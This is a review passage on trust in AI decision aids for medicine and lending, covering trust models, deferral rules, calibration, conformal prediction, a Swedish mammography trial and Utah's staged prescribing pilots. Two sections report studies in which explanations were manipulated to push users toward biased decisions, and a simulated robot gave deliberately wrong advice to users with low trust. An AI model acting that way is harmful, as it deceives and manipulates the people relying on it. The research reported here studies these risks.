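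The comparison was somewhat unfair to OPTIMo because the researchers removed the evidence about people's behaviour that it normally uses, so that all three models had the same information. The Beta model also relied on regular ratings, using each person's first ten and a new one every ten trials after that. Its error fell to 0.059 with a new rating every two trials and rose to 0.085 with one every 25. Since most people's trust settled after the early trials, a useful comparison would be a model that simply repeats the latest rating.

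The model also assumes that the system's reliability stays constant and that everyone learns immediately whether the system was right. Neither assumption suits lending or much of medicine. A loan may take years to go bad, and a doctor may never learn what happened to a patient who moved to another hospital. Without a known outcome, the model would have no success or failure to count, although the user's trust might still change.

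### Types of user

The Beta model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang grouped the 39 people by how well it predicted their trust ratings and by how high those ratings were, and found three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" had wide swings in trust, and "disbelievers" trusted very little throughout. Because the grouping depends partly on the model's errors, the types reflect how well the model fits as much as they reflect differences between people.

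*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) found the same three types among 130 people who worked with a less reliable threat detector, which was right between 62% and 70% of the time. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow its alerts without checking, and tended to be more neurotic and to expect less from the technology. Oscillators tended to be more extraverted. A decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) using seven characteristics assigned people to the right type 70% of the time. However, Chung and Yang had tested 28 characteristics, so some of the seven may have stood out by chance.

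The number of types probably depends on what researchers measure. Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) found two groups in a simulated driving study, *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*. "Confident" people started with more trust than "skeptical" people, lost it more slowly when the car braked late and hard, and had more of it during the recovery. Giving each group its own model improved predictions and required less data than a separate model for every person. A hospital could use such groups to make a rough first guess about a new doctor's trust, but the guess would be wrong for many doctors.

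### Trust that depends on more than performance

Lee and See's review distinguishes three kinds of information that support trust: how well a system performs, how it works and what it is for. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) criticises computational models for usually reducing trust to performance. For example, a client may stop trusting an automated investment adviser after learning that the bank earns a commission on the recommended funds, even if every recommendation so far has made money. The Beta model would still predict high trust, because it has recorded no failures.

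Zahedi and colleagues propose that people consider several possible accounts of how a system works and what it is trying to achieve. Their trust depends on how likely they think each account is, and how likely the system would be to meet their expectations if that account were true. Suppose the client thinks there is an 80% chance that the adviser serves clients, in which case it would meet their needs 95% of the time, and a 20% chance that it serves the bank, in which case it would do so 30% of the time. The overall probability is 82%:

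0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82

If news of the commission makes the two accounts equally likely, the probability falls to 62.5%, although the adviser has performed no worse.

In this framework, trust is appropriate when the person's probability matches the system's real one. Both are then on the same scale, which avoids the problem of comparing a rating with an accuracy figure. One drawback is that trust becomes very close to a belief about the system, or perceived trustworthiness. Another is that software would have to work out which accounts each user has in mind, which is much harder than counting successes and failures.

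### Adapting advice to the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* tested whether adapting to trust improves decisions, using doctors as well as lay people. The doctors diagnosed 30 invented patients from their symptoms, choosing among four conditions. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and confidence score, gave a final answer, learned the right one and rated their trust from 0 to 10. The lay participants did the same with science questions.

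When the doctors and the AI disagreed, what the doctors did depended heavily on how much they trusted it. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then changed what the AI showed according to the user's trust. When trust was 4 or lower, the AI added a short explanation in favour of its answer. Across the diagnosis task and two versions of the science task, this reduced under-reliance at those moments by 13 to 31% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10 to 19%. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23% and improved accuracy by 8 to 20%. Doctors who saw supporting explanations on every case, rather than only when their trust was low, became less accurate overall.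 In a separate experiment with lay people, making those with high trust wait ten seconds before their final answer also reduced over-reliance.

These results are promising, but people reported their trust after every case, so the AI didn't have to estimate it. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from the record of each session, their methods were poor at finding the moments when it was very high or very low. The best score for either was 0.5, where 1 means finding every such moment with no false alarms. A program would score 0.5 if there were 20 moments of low trust and it flagged 20 moments, only 10 of them correctly. It would miss half of the moments when it was meant to help and interrupt people needlessly at 10 others. Guo and Yang's small average error doesn't solve this problem, since a model can predict most ratings well and still miss the extremes.

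High trust is also not always a mistake. A trust rating of 9 or 10 was probably too high in the diagnosis task, where the simulated AI was right about 71% of the time and the doctors were right 74% of the time without it. But the researchers acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user, and encouraging doubt could then do more harm than good. A better system would intervene only when the user's trust didn't match the system's reliability, so it would need good estimates of both.

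Little of this work involved the people who would use such systems in hospitals and banks. The models of trust are mostly based on studies of people doing simulated tasks with pumps, drones or cars. *Adjust for Trust* did test doctors, but only 20 in each condition, who were recruited through an online platform and diagnosed invented patients. Its follow-up with a real language model used only lay people. None of these experiments tested whether adapting to trust helps loan officers or financial advisers. A lender could personalise the risk signals it shows each loan officer without estimating trust.

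### The objection that this is manipulation

A program that can predict when someone will accept its advice can also be used to manipulate them. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) showed how easily this could be done. They trained a small neural network to predict people's final decisions from the case, the AI's recommendation and its explanation, which gave a score for how much each fact had contributed. They then searched for scores that would push people towards a chosen decision while still appearing to support the AI's recommendation.

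In one test, Li and Yin altered the explanations' scores to push people towards favouring men over women when guessing who earned more than $50,000 a year, and white over Black defendants when predicting who would commit another crime. People who saw the altered scores made significantly more unfair decisions in both tasks than people who saw ordinary explanations, although the AI's recommendations were the same. They did not rate the altered explanations as less transparent or useful. Li and Yin also used the method to push people towards decisions that were more likely to be right, and accuracy improved in three of four tasks. But these explanations were also false, because their scores no longer described how the AI had reached its answer.

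Manipulation can also arise without anyone intending it. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that advises a person whether to put on protective gear before entering a building. The robot planned its advice to protect the person's health and save time, and used the Beta model to predict their trust. When the researchers programmed it to assume that people with low trust would do the opposite of what it said, the best plan was sometimes to give the wrong advice on purpose. Adding a reward for gaining trust, largest at the start, corrected this in the simulation, where the robot could gain trust only by giving correct advice. In a bank, where a friendly manner can also increase trust, the same reward could encourage the wrong behaviour.

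Supporters can reply that every interface influences its users, and that a good teacher also adapts to a student's confidence. *Adjust for Trust* says that such systems should not misrepresent what the AI believes, which would rule out one of the messages it tested. That message, which didn't help, told people with low trust that the AI was thinking when it was doing no extra reasoning. The paper also recommends telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

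Honest explanations can still be a problem if the system decides who sees them. A doctor with a trust level of 6 would not see the reasons for doubt shown to a colleague with a level of 9 for the same patient, and might reasonably object after making a mistake. Letting every user open the full explanation on request would largely answer that objection, and the system could still choose what to show first. But this access would not protect a client from a bank that used estimates of trust to time its sales. Li and Yin's participants generally did not notice that explanations had changed, so clients probably would not detect such misuse, and someone outside the bank would have to check how it used the estimates.

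## The view that the AI should estimate its own reliability and hand over doubtful cases

If people often can't tell good advice from bad, a calculation could be used to decide who handles each case. In this approach, called deferral, the AI system estimates how likely it is to be right about a particular patient or borrower, decides the case if that probability is high and otherwise hands it to a person. Deferral addresses the weakness of documentation and labels, which describe a system as a whole and can't show which of its answers are wrong.

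An invented example shows the appeal. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions about 1,000 cases. It reports high confidence on 700 of them and is right on 96% of those. On the other 300 it is right 76% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 90%:

0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 76% = 90%

A human expert is right 88% of the time in both groups. If the AI decides the 700 cases and the expert decides the 300, accuracy rises to 93.6%:

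0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 88% = 93.6%

That is 64 mistakes, compared with 100 for the AI alone and 120 for the expert alone, and the expert handles fewer than a third of the cases. But the gain depends on the expert being better than the AI on those 300 cases. If they were also hard for people, and the expert got only 70% of them right, overall accuracy would be 88.2%, and it would be better to let the AI decide every case. A good deferral rule therefore has to account for how well the person would do, as well as how doubtful the AI's answer is.

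### Calibrating the confidence score

The simplest rule uses the AI's own confidence score. To check whether such scores are calibrated, researchers sort a system's answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE), which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes as the common measure, is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

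ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) × |accuracy_*b* − confidence_*b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b* and *n* is the total. If the AI in the example reports 96% confidence on the 700 cases and 90% on the 300, its ECE is 4.2 percentage points:

0.7 × |96% − 96%| + 0.3 × |76% − 90%| = 4.2%

A low ECE doesn't make a score useful for routing. The AI is right on 90% of the 1,000 cases, so if it reported 90% confidence on all of them, its ECE would be zero. But because every case would have the same score, the scores couldn't be used to choose which 300 to hand over.

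*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that neural networks had become less well calibrated even as they made fewer mistakes, and that a simple correction called temperature scaling often fixed this better than more complicated methods. A network gives each possible answer a raw score, *z*, and converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number, *T*, before the conversion:

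*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ exp(*z_j* / *T*)

Engineers choose *T* using cases with known answers that they held back from training. A *T* above 1 lowers confidence. For example, if the raw scores for "yes" and "no" differ by 4, the network's confidence is 98%, and a *T* of 2 reduces it to 88%.

Temperature scaling corrects the network's percentages without changing its answers, so its accuracy stays the same. On yes-or-no questions, the cases also stay in the same order from most to least confident, so the AI gets no better at identifying its own mistakes. A hospital that hands over everything below 90% would now hand over more cases, but one that hands over the 300 least confident cases would pick the same 300 as before.

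### Comparing a case with past cases

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a different score for that purpose. Their trust score ignores the model's stated confidence and checks whether its prediction fits similar cases with known answers. The method first removes outliers, by discarding a set fraction of the past cases in each class that have the fewest close neighbours. It then measures how far the new case is from what remains:

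trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

Suppose a credit model predicts that a business will repay. If the business is at a distance of 2 from the nearest past borrower who repaid and 6 from the nearest who defaulted, the trust score is 3. If those distances are 4 and 2, the score is 0.5, a warning that the business looks more like the defaulters. A lender could send all low-scoring applications to a loan officer.

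In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the trust score separated right from wrong predictions better than the model's own confidence score did when the data had a small or moderate number of features. It did less well on data with very many features, such as images, where the results depended on how the researchers measured distance. It is therefore more promising for tables of borrower data than for medical scans.

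Jiang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a model with a high trust score probably agrees with the best possible classifier for the data. Even that classifier makes mistakes when businesses with the same record have different outcomes. The trust score can therefore catch an unreasonable prediction, but not a reasonable one that turns out to be wrong. Because the score is a ratio, distances of 20 and 60 give the same result as distances of 2 and 6, even though the first business is much less like any past borrower, so a lender would need to check the distances as well.

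### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction shows a model's uncertainty by returning a set of possible answers. For a patient with an unclear scan, the set might contain two diagnoses instead of one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that a large set indicates high uncertainty and that the method works with any predictive model. The user chooses an error level, *α*, and the method guarantees that the set will contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − *α*.

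*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the standard procedure. It needs *n* cases with known answers that the model has not trained on. Each case gets a score, *s*, for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer. The cut-off, *q*, is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, when the scores run from lowest to highest. For a new case *x*, the set contains every answer *y* that scores no worse than the cut-off:

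*C*(*x*) = {*y* : *s*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *q*}

With 99 past patients and an error level of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. For a patient whose three possible diagnoses have probabilities of 92%, 5% and 3%, the set contains only the first. For a patient with probabilities of 45%, 38% and 17%, it contains the first two, and the patient could go to a doctor.

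The guarantee holds because the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the old scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the old ones or, more exactly, that the patients were equally likely to arrive in any order.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Suppose a rule lets the AI decide whenever the set contains one answer. Of 1,000 cases, 600 might have sets with one answer, which is right 85% of the time, and 400 might have sets with several answers, which include the right one 97.5% of the time. The sets contain the right answer in 900 cases, as guaranteed, but the AI is right in only 85% of the cases it decides alone.

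Averages can hide differences between groups in the same way. If established businesses make up 80% of a lender's applicants and their sets are right 95% of the time, the sets for new businesses could be right only 70% of the time and the average would still be 90%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that many users want a prediction to be valid for a given individual, and that no method can guarantee this exactly without assumptions about the data. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) explains that when the prediction is a range of numbers, the ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average to be valid for almost every individual. A lender with enough past cases from new businesses can still calculate a separate cut-off for them, which restores the guarantee for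 that group, but it can't do this for every combination of facts that makes an applicant unusual.

### Learning when the human would do better

Unlike these methods, learning to defer also accounts for how well the person would do, using records of human decisions. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system of this kind developed at Google and DeepMind. CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic AI without changing it. For each past case, it needs only the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true answer, such as a biopsy result.

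CoDoC uses these records to estimate what would happen to two measures if clinicians took over all cases with a particular AI score, *z*. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. In simplified form, the calculation is:

advantage(*z*) = *λ* × change in sensitivity + (1 − *λ*) × change in specificity

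The hospital chooses *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, according to how much it values each measure. CoDoC defers when the advantage is positive.

Suppose the AI classifies all mammograms in a certain range of scores as clear, and that this range contains 2% of the women with cancer and 5% of the women without it. In the past, clinicians caught 60% of those cancers and cleared 90% of the healthy women. Handing these cases to clinicians would raise overall sensitivity by 1.2 percentage points (60% of 2%) and lower specificity by 0.5 (10% of 5%). If *λ* is 0.5, the advantage of deferring is 0.35, so CoDoC defers to the clinician. If *λ* is 0.2, the advantage is −0.16, so it uses the AI's classification. The choice of *λ* depends on how many false alarms a hospital would accept to find one more cancer, which can't be determined from the data.

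Because cancers are rare in screening, a handful of cases can distort these estimates. CoDoC therefore smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. With plenty of data, smoothing made almost no difference compared with searching for the best cut-offs, but it helped in a US dataset with only 26 cancers to learn the rule from.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two people read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. Using CoDoC to decide when to defer to this process would have reduced the number of women called back for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000 while finding as many cancers. It would also have reduced the number of human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7.

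CoDoC's results for tuberculosis were mixed. The researchers combined radiologists' decisions with five commercial AI programs, using chest X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Bangladesh. CoDoC improved the specificity of three programs by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, but it did not improve the two most accurate ones. Even when the researchers gave the deferral rule an unfair advantage by fitting it directly to the test cases and allowing it up to ten separate ranges of scores, there was almost nothing to gain. The radiologists were less accurate overall than all five programs, and the confidence scores of the best two didn't identify a group of cases where the radiologists did better.

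These were simulations that combined AI scores with decisions clinicians had already made, so Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical. The simulations show that the errors of clinicians and AI often differ enough for routing cases between them to help, but they don't show how clinicians would perform if they saw only the deferred cases.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomized trial in Sweden provides stronger evidence, although it tested a more cautious form of routing. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared AI-supported screening with the usual reading by two radiologists in about 106,000 women (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

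The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a 12% reduction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial did establish that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse than the usual method on this measure, which was the margin the researchers had set in advance.

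In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an AI scored each mammogram in one group from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Only 7.2% of the mammograms in the AI group scored 10, and the total number of readings was 44.2% lower than in the other group.

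So the AI never decided a case alone. Its score determined how much human attention each case received, and it measured the risk of cancer, not the AI's doubt. A rule based only on confidence would give less human attention to a mammogram that almost certainly showed cancer, whereas in Sweden such a mammogram got a second reader.

The radiologists also saw the AI's risk scores and, after reading a higher-risk scan by themselves, its marks on suspicious spots. The trial can't separate the effects of this advice from those of routing. Routing clearly saved work, but the advice probably explains most of the additional cancers found. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which two readers found more cancers than one, so using fewer readers would not be expected to increase detection.

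Lång and colleagues' earlier report on the trial, covering the first 80,000 women, gives some idea of what would happen if the AI cleared low-risk scans by itself. In the AI group, the cancers that screening detected were distributed like this:

| AI score | Women | Cancers detected | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

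If no radiologist had read the scans scored 1 to 7, radiologists would have done about two-thirds fewer of the remaining readings, and screening would have missed six of the 244 cancers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else the radiologists could do with the time. The table leaves out any cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

Other researchers have studied systems that do clear scans without a radiologist. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that these systems handled an average of 42.3% of chest X-rays, although the share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% between studies. Their average sensitivity was 97.8%, so they missed about 2 in 100 abnormal scans. The review puts radiologists' sensitivity between 53.6% and 95.5%, depending on their experience and the condition. Based on these figures, a cautious system could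 clear many normal X-rays at least as safely as people do, but the comparison is rough because the AI and the radiologists didn't read the same scans.

### Whether language models' confidence can be used for routing

A language model can state its confidence in an answer as a percentage, but it generates that number as text, and the number may not match how often the model is right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested such scores in two trivia tournaments. Teams drawn from 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose what to submit.

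Relying on the confidence scores led to the right answer only 52.3% of the time, barely better than chance. In one case, an agent named the wrong chemical element with 93% confidence, while another named the right one with 87%. The scores helped very little in cases where the person and the AI would give different answers, which are the cases that matter for routing. Scores might still look reasonable overall if they are higher on easy questions than on hard ones.

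On other questions, the agents had to decide for themselves when they were confident enough to answer, which is close to a deferral decision. When they answered, they were wrong 29.4% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the human players. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents during games than they would have with the agents left on.

This result may not generalize far. The question writers targeted known weaknesses of AI, and the models were well behind the best ones available in late 2026. Teams cited confidence scores as the reason for only 2.2% of their decisions, so the 52.3% may rest on few cases. Different people built the agents, so a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. A hospital using a single model could check the model's scores against its own cases and correct them.

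The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that models may also contain better information about their reliability than their answers normally convey. It therefore makes sense to test the internal probabilities for routing, where the developer provides them, as well as the stated percentage. A deferral rule can use a confidence score without showing it to anyone, so how people respond to seeing the score is a separate question.

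Deferral can also be safe but save little work. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* tested clinical software and language models on messages from patients covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In one proposed arrangement, the AI would send a clinician every message that might indicate a medical danger. To avoid missing dangerous messages, it would send 729 of every 1,000.

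### When the patients, borrowers or readers change

Every deferral rule is based on past cases, so it can fail without warning when new cases differ. Suppose that, in the opening example, the AI's accuracy on the 700 confident cases falls from 96% to 86% because the hospital now serves a different population. The team's accuracy drops to 86.6%, below the 88% the expert would achieve alone. The confidence scores might not change, so the expert would still see only the other 300 cases.

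Dvijotham and colleagues tested such a change by using their UK and US mammography AI at a US screening centre whose patients it had not trained on, where it was less accurate. They then fitted the deferral rule to 8,783 local mammograms, 139 of them with cancer. At about the same sensitivity, the combination of AI and readers had a specificity 4.9 percentage points higher than the AI's and 3.2 points higher than the local readers', with 55% fewer human readings. A deferral rule can therefore make up for some of an AI's weaknesses at a new site, but only if the hospital has local cases with known outcomes.

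Lenders have more trouble getting such cases, because they learn outcomes late, and only for approved loans. A confidence score or conformal set calibrated on those loans is weak evidence about the kinds of applicants a lender usually refuses. The lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of these applicants and accepting some losses.

Confident errors are a problem even when nothing changes. In the opening example, 28 of the team's 64 mistakes are among the 700 cases that no human sees. If the expert checked a random 10% of those cases, they would find about three of the 28. Such checks are enough to reveal a large fall in accuracy over time, but they would miss most of the individual mistakes.

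Better software doesn't necessarily remove these errors. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the mammogram AI used in the Swedish trial with a newer version. The newer one gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. But it gave that score to only 44.5% of interval cancers, about the same as before. Under the Swedish rule, most of the women who later developed these cancers would have had one reader instead of two. The AI was not necessarily at fault, since Lång and colleagues note that only about 20 to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

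Routing can also change how people work. In ordinary Swedish screening, radiologists found cancer in about one woman in 200, compared with one in 14 among women with a score of 10. The trial's designers expected that knowing this would make radiologists quicker to call back high-risk women and slower to call back low-risk ones, which they considered an advantage. The radiologists still used their own judgement. They were told to call back the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but Hernström and colleagues report that they called back only 38.9% of them.

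CoDoC's tests could not capture such changes, because the clinicians had made their decisions while reading the normal mix of cases. CoDoC improved the results of every UK reader whose decisions it had not learned from, which suggests it doesn't depend on the habits of particular people. But a radiologist who sees only difficult scans might do better with more time for each one, or worse because of fatigue and less practice with normal scans. In the opening example, routing is no longer better than the AI alone if the expert's accuracy on the 300 cases falls from 88% to below 76%.

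Lång and colleagues also warn that if AI-supported reading proves safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much. They argue that hospitals using such systems need to monitor the AI's performance. Someone other than the AI then has to decide how much error to accept, and have the authority to change the deferral rule or stop using it.

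## The view that institutions should grant trust in stages

Hospitals, banks and regulators can judge how often an AI system goes wrong better than any one doctor or loan officer can, because they see many more cases. Suppose a diagnostic program makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000. A doctor who uses it for 300 patients a year has a 74% chance of seeing none of these mistakes that year (0.999³⁰⁰), and might reasonably conclude that the program is safe. A hospital group with 100 such doctors would have about 30 mistakes a year to study. A loan officer may change jobs before the loans they approved go bad, but the bank still has the records.

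On this view, an institution should test a system, let it do a few things under close supervision, and give it more freedom only as the evidence supports it. This is usually called staged autonomy. Someone still has to judge individual cases, but the institution decides which cases the system may handle and how closely people check them.

### The Utah prescribing pilot

A pilot that began in Utah on October 5, 2026 is an example of granting trust in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that costs $4.99 a month and writes first-time prescriptions for acne. Patients scan their face and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne, picks one of eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Utah law normally requires a licensed prescriber, but the state waived that requirement for the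 pilot, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

Physicians check less of the AI's work as the number of patients grows:

| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 400 | The AI sends prescriptions itself, and physicians review all of them afterwards, every week |
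| All later patients | Physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month |

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company can move to the next stage only if enough patients have been treated, physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions, and the AI has not missed a single "hard stop". Hard stops are rules that make the AI refuse a patient or call in a human, for example because the patient is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing everything.

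The state also limited the harm a mistake could do. The AI can't prescribe pills, and the most likely side effects of the creams and gels are redness, dryness and peeling. The office says it is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. This precaution matters because a pilot with a few hundred patients can provide only limited evidence of safety.

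### What 100 or 500 cases can show

If a tool makes a mistake in a share *p* of cases, the probability that it gets through *n* cases without one is:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

A tool that is wrong 1% of the time would therefore have a 37% chance of a perfect record over 100 cases (0.99¹⁰⁰). To see which error rates a perfect record rules out, statisticians often look for the rate that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives:

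*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

Any higher error rate would make the record even less likely. The results for different numbers of cases are:

| Cases without a mistake | Highest plausible error rate | Mistakes per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

An error rate of 0.6% might be acceptable for acne cream but not for a drug that can kill a patient who shouldn't take it. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones and that the reviewers catch every mistake.

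Nolla needs only 95% agreement, which allows five disagreements in 100 cases. A tool that physicians would disagree with 10% of the time in the long run would still have about a 6% chance of passing. Utah set a stricter standard for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. That AI needs more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A lower standard for Nolla may be reasonable, since doctors can legitimately choose different creams for the same patient, but it also makes the test weaker evidence about serious mistakes.

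The hard stops are meant to prevent those, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks, because only patients who should trigger a hard stop can show whether the AI misses one. If ten of the first 100 patients should have triggered one and the AI stopped all ten, it might still miss up to 26% of such patients in future (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Testing the rules on many invented patients would help, and Utah's office has outside auditors stress-test them.

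Nolla also tested its app before the launch. Its chief medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports over 96% agreement with doctors in internal tests. Large tests like these reduce the role of chance, but they can't show how well the app works when real patients take bad photographs or leave things out of their medical history.

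### Agreement with doctors is not the same as being right

Utah evaluates the AI that the company Doctronic uses to renew existing prescriptions mainly by how often physicians agree with it. Two doctors may disagree without either being wrong, so it is useful to compare that rate with how often doctors agree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation to the medical licensing board reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and that when it erred, it was generally too cautious.

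Agreement can also make the AI look better than it is, because a physician who only has to approve its prescription may accept one they would not have chosen themselves. Asking some reviewers to prescribe before they see the AI's choice would be a fairer test, although it would take more of their time.

An average can hide differences between drugs too. Doctronic's AI handles nearly 200 medications, and under the original agreement it could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. If those had been spread evenly over ten groups of drugs, each group would have had 25 cases, and a group with no errors could still plausibly have had an error rate as high as 11%. Utah has since changed the agreement so that each group must reach 250 prescriptions before it advances. With no errors in 250 cases, the highest plausible error rate for a group is 1.2%. The state now extends trust to each group of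 drugs separately and not to the whole system, which gives its trust what Lee and See call specificity.

The monthly checks in the last stage have a similar weakness while a pilot is small. If Nolla wrote 200 prescriptions a month, physicians might check only 20. If the share of bad prescriptions rose to 5%, physicians would have a 36% chance of finding none of them in the next check (0.95²⁰). Patients' complaints might reveal the problem sooner, and physicians must review every case where a patient reports harm.

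### Who sets the stages

The Doctronic pilot also caused a dispute about who should make these decisions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining to the state that the board had learned of the agreement only after the fact. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The state continued the pilot but removed two drugs from the list. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected to the pilot's design because human review is continuous at first and later becomes occasional.

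The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early progress report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, supports neither side strongly. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. But a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request, so the lack of incidents is evidence about the AI and the practitioner together, and only weak evidence about what would happen without the practitioner.

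The board's complaint points to a weakness of the institutional view, which is that institutions have aims of their own. Utah's office must foster innovation as well as protect the public. A bank that tests a credit model may care more about its own losses than about the good applicants it turns away. Utah did respond to the criticism. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews.

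### Measuring more than agreement

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose a more general scheme with three levels of authority. At the first level, the AI only detects problems and alerts people. Once it has proved reliable, it may make recommendations, and a human reviews every one. If there is convincing evidence that its behaviour is safe and stable, it may act directly in clearly defined cases under supervision. Nolla's AI started at the second level and will move to the third once physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance.

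The scheme assumes a system with four layers. Fixed clinical rules form the core, and an AI assistant checks their results against the patient's circumstances. Doubtful cases go from cheaper AI models to better ones and finally to a human. Zabolotnii and colleagues suggest 16 metrics, three for each layer and four for the whole system:

| Part of the system | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Clinical rules | Share of clinical situations the rules cover; stability of their results after updates; share of rule changes with a documented clinical reason |
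| AI assistant | Share of the information it receives that is relevant; how current that information is; share of answers that stay the same when someone rephrases the question |
| Passing cases upwards | Share of cases that really needed a higher tier; cost per case at each tier; reduction in false alarms from one tier to the next |
| Human supervision | Average time per review; share of AI outputs that reviewers change; critical cases as a share of all cases reaching them |
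| Whole system | Share of outputs with a complete trail of evidence; gap between confidence and accuracy; share of actions within the AI's permitted limits; stability of the metrics over time |

The list is useful because it covers things an accuracy figure misses. An accurate program might still send reviewers so many false alarms that they stop reading carefully, and the metrics for human supervision could reveal this. But Zabolotnii and colleagues offer the metrics as a starting point and have not set thresholds or tested them on data, so a hospital couldn't yet use the list to decide whether an AI should move up a level.

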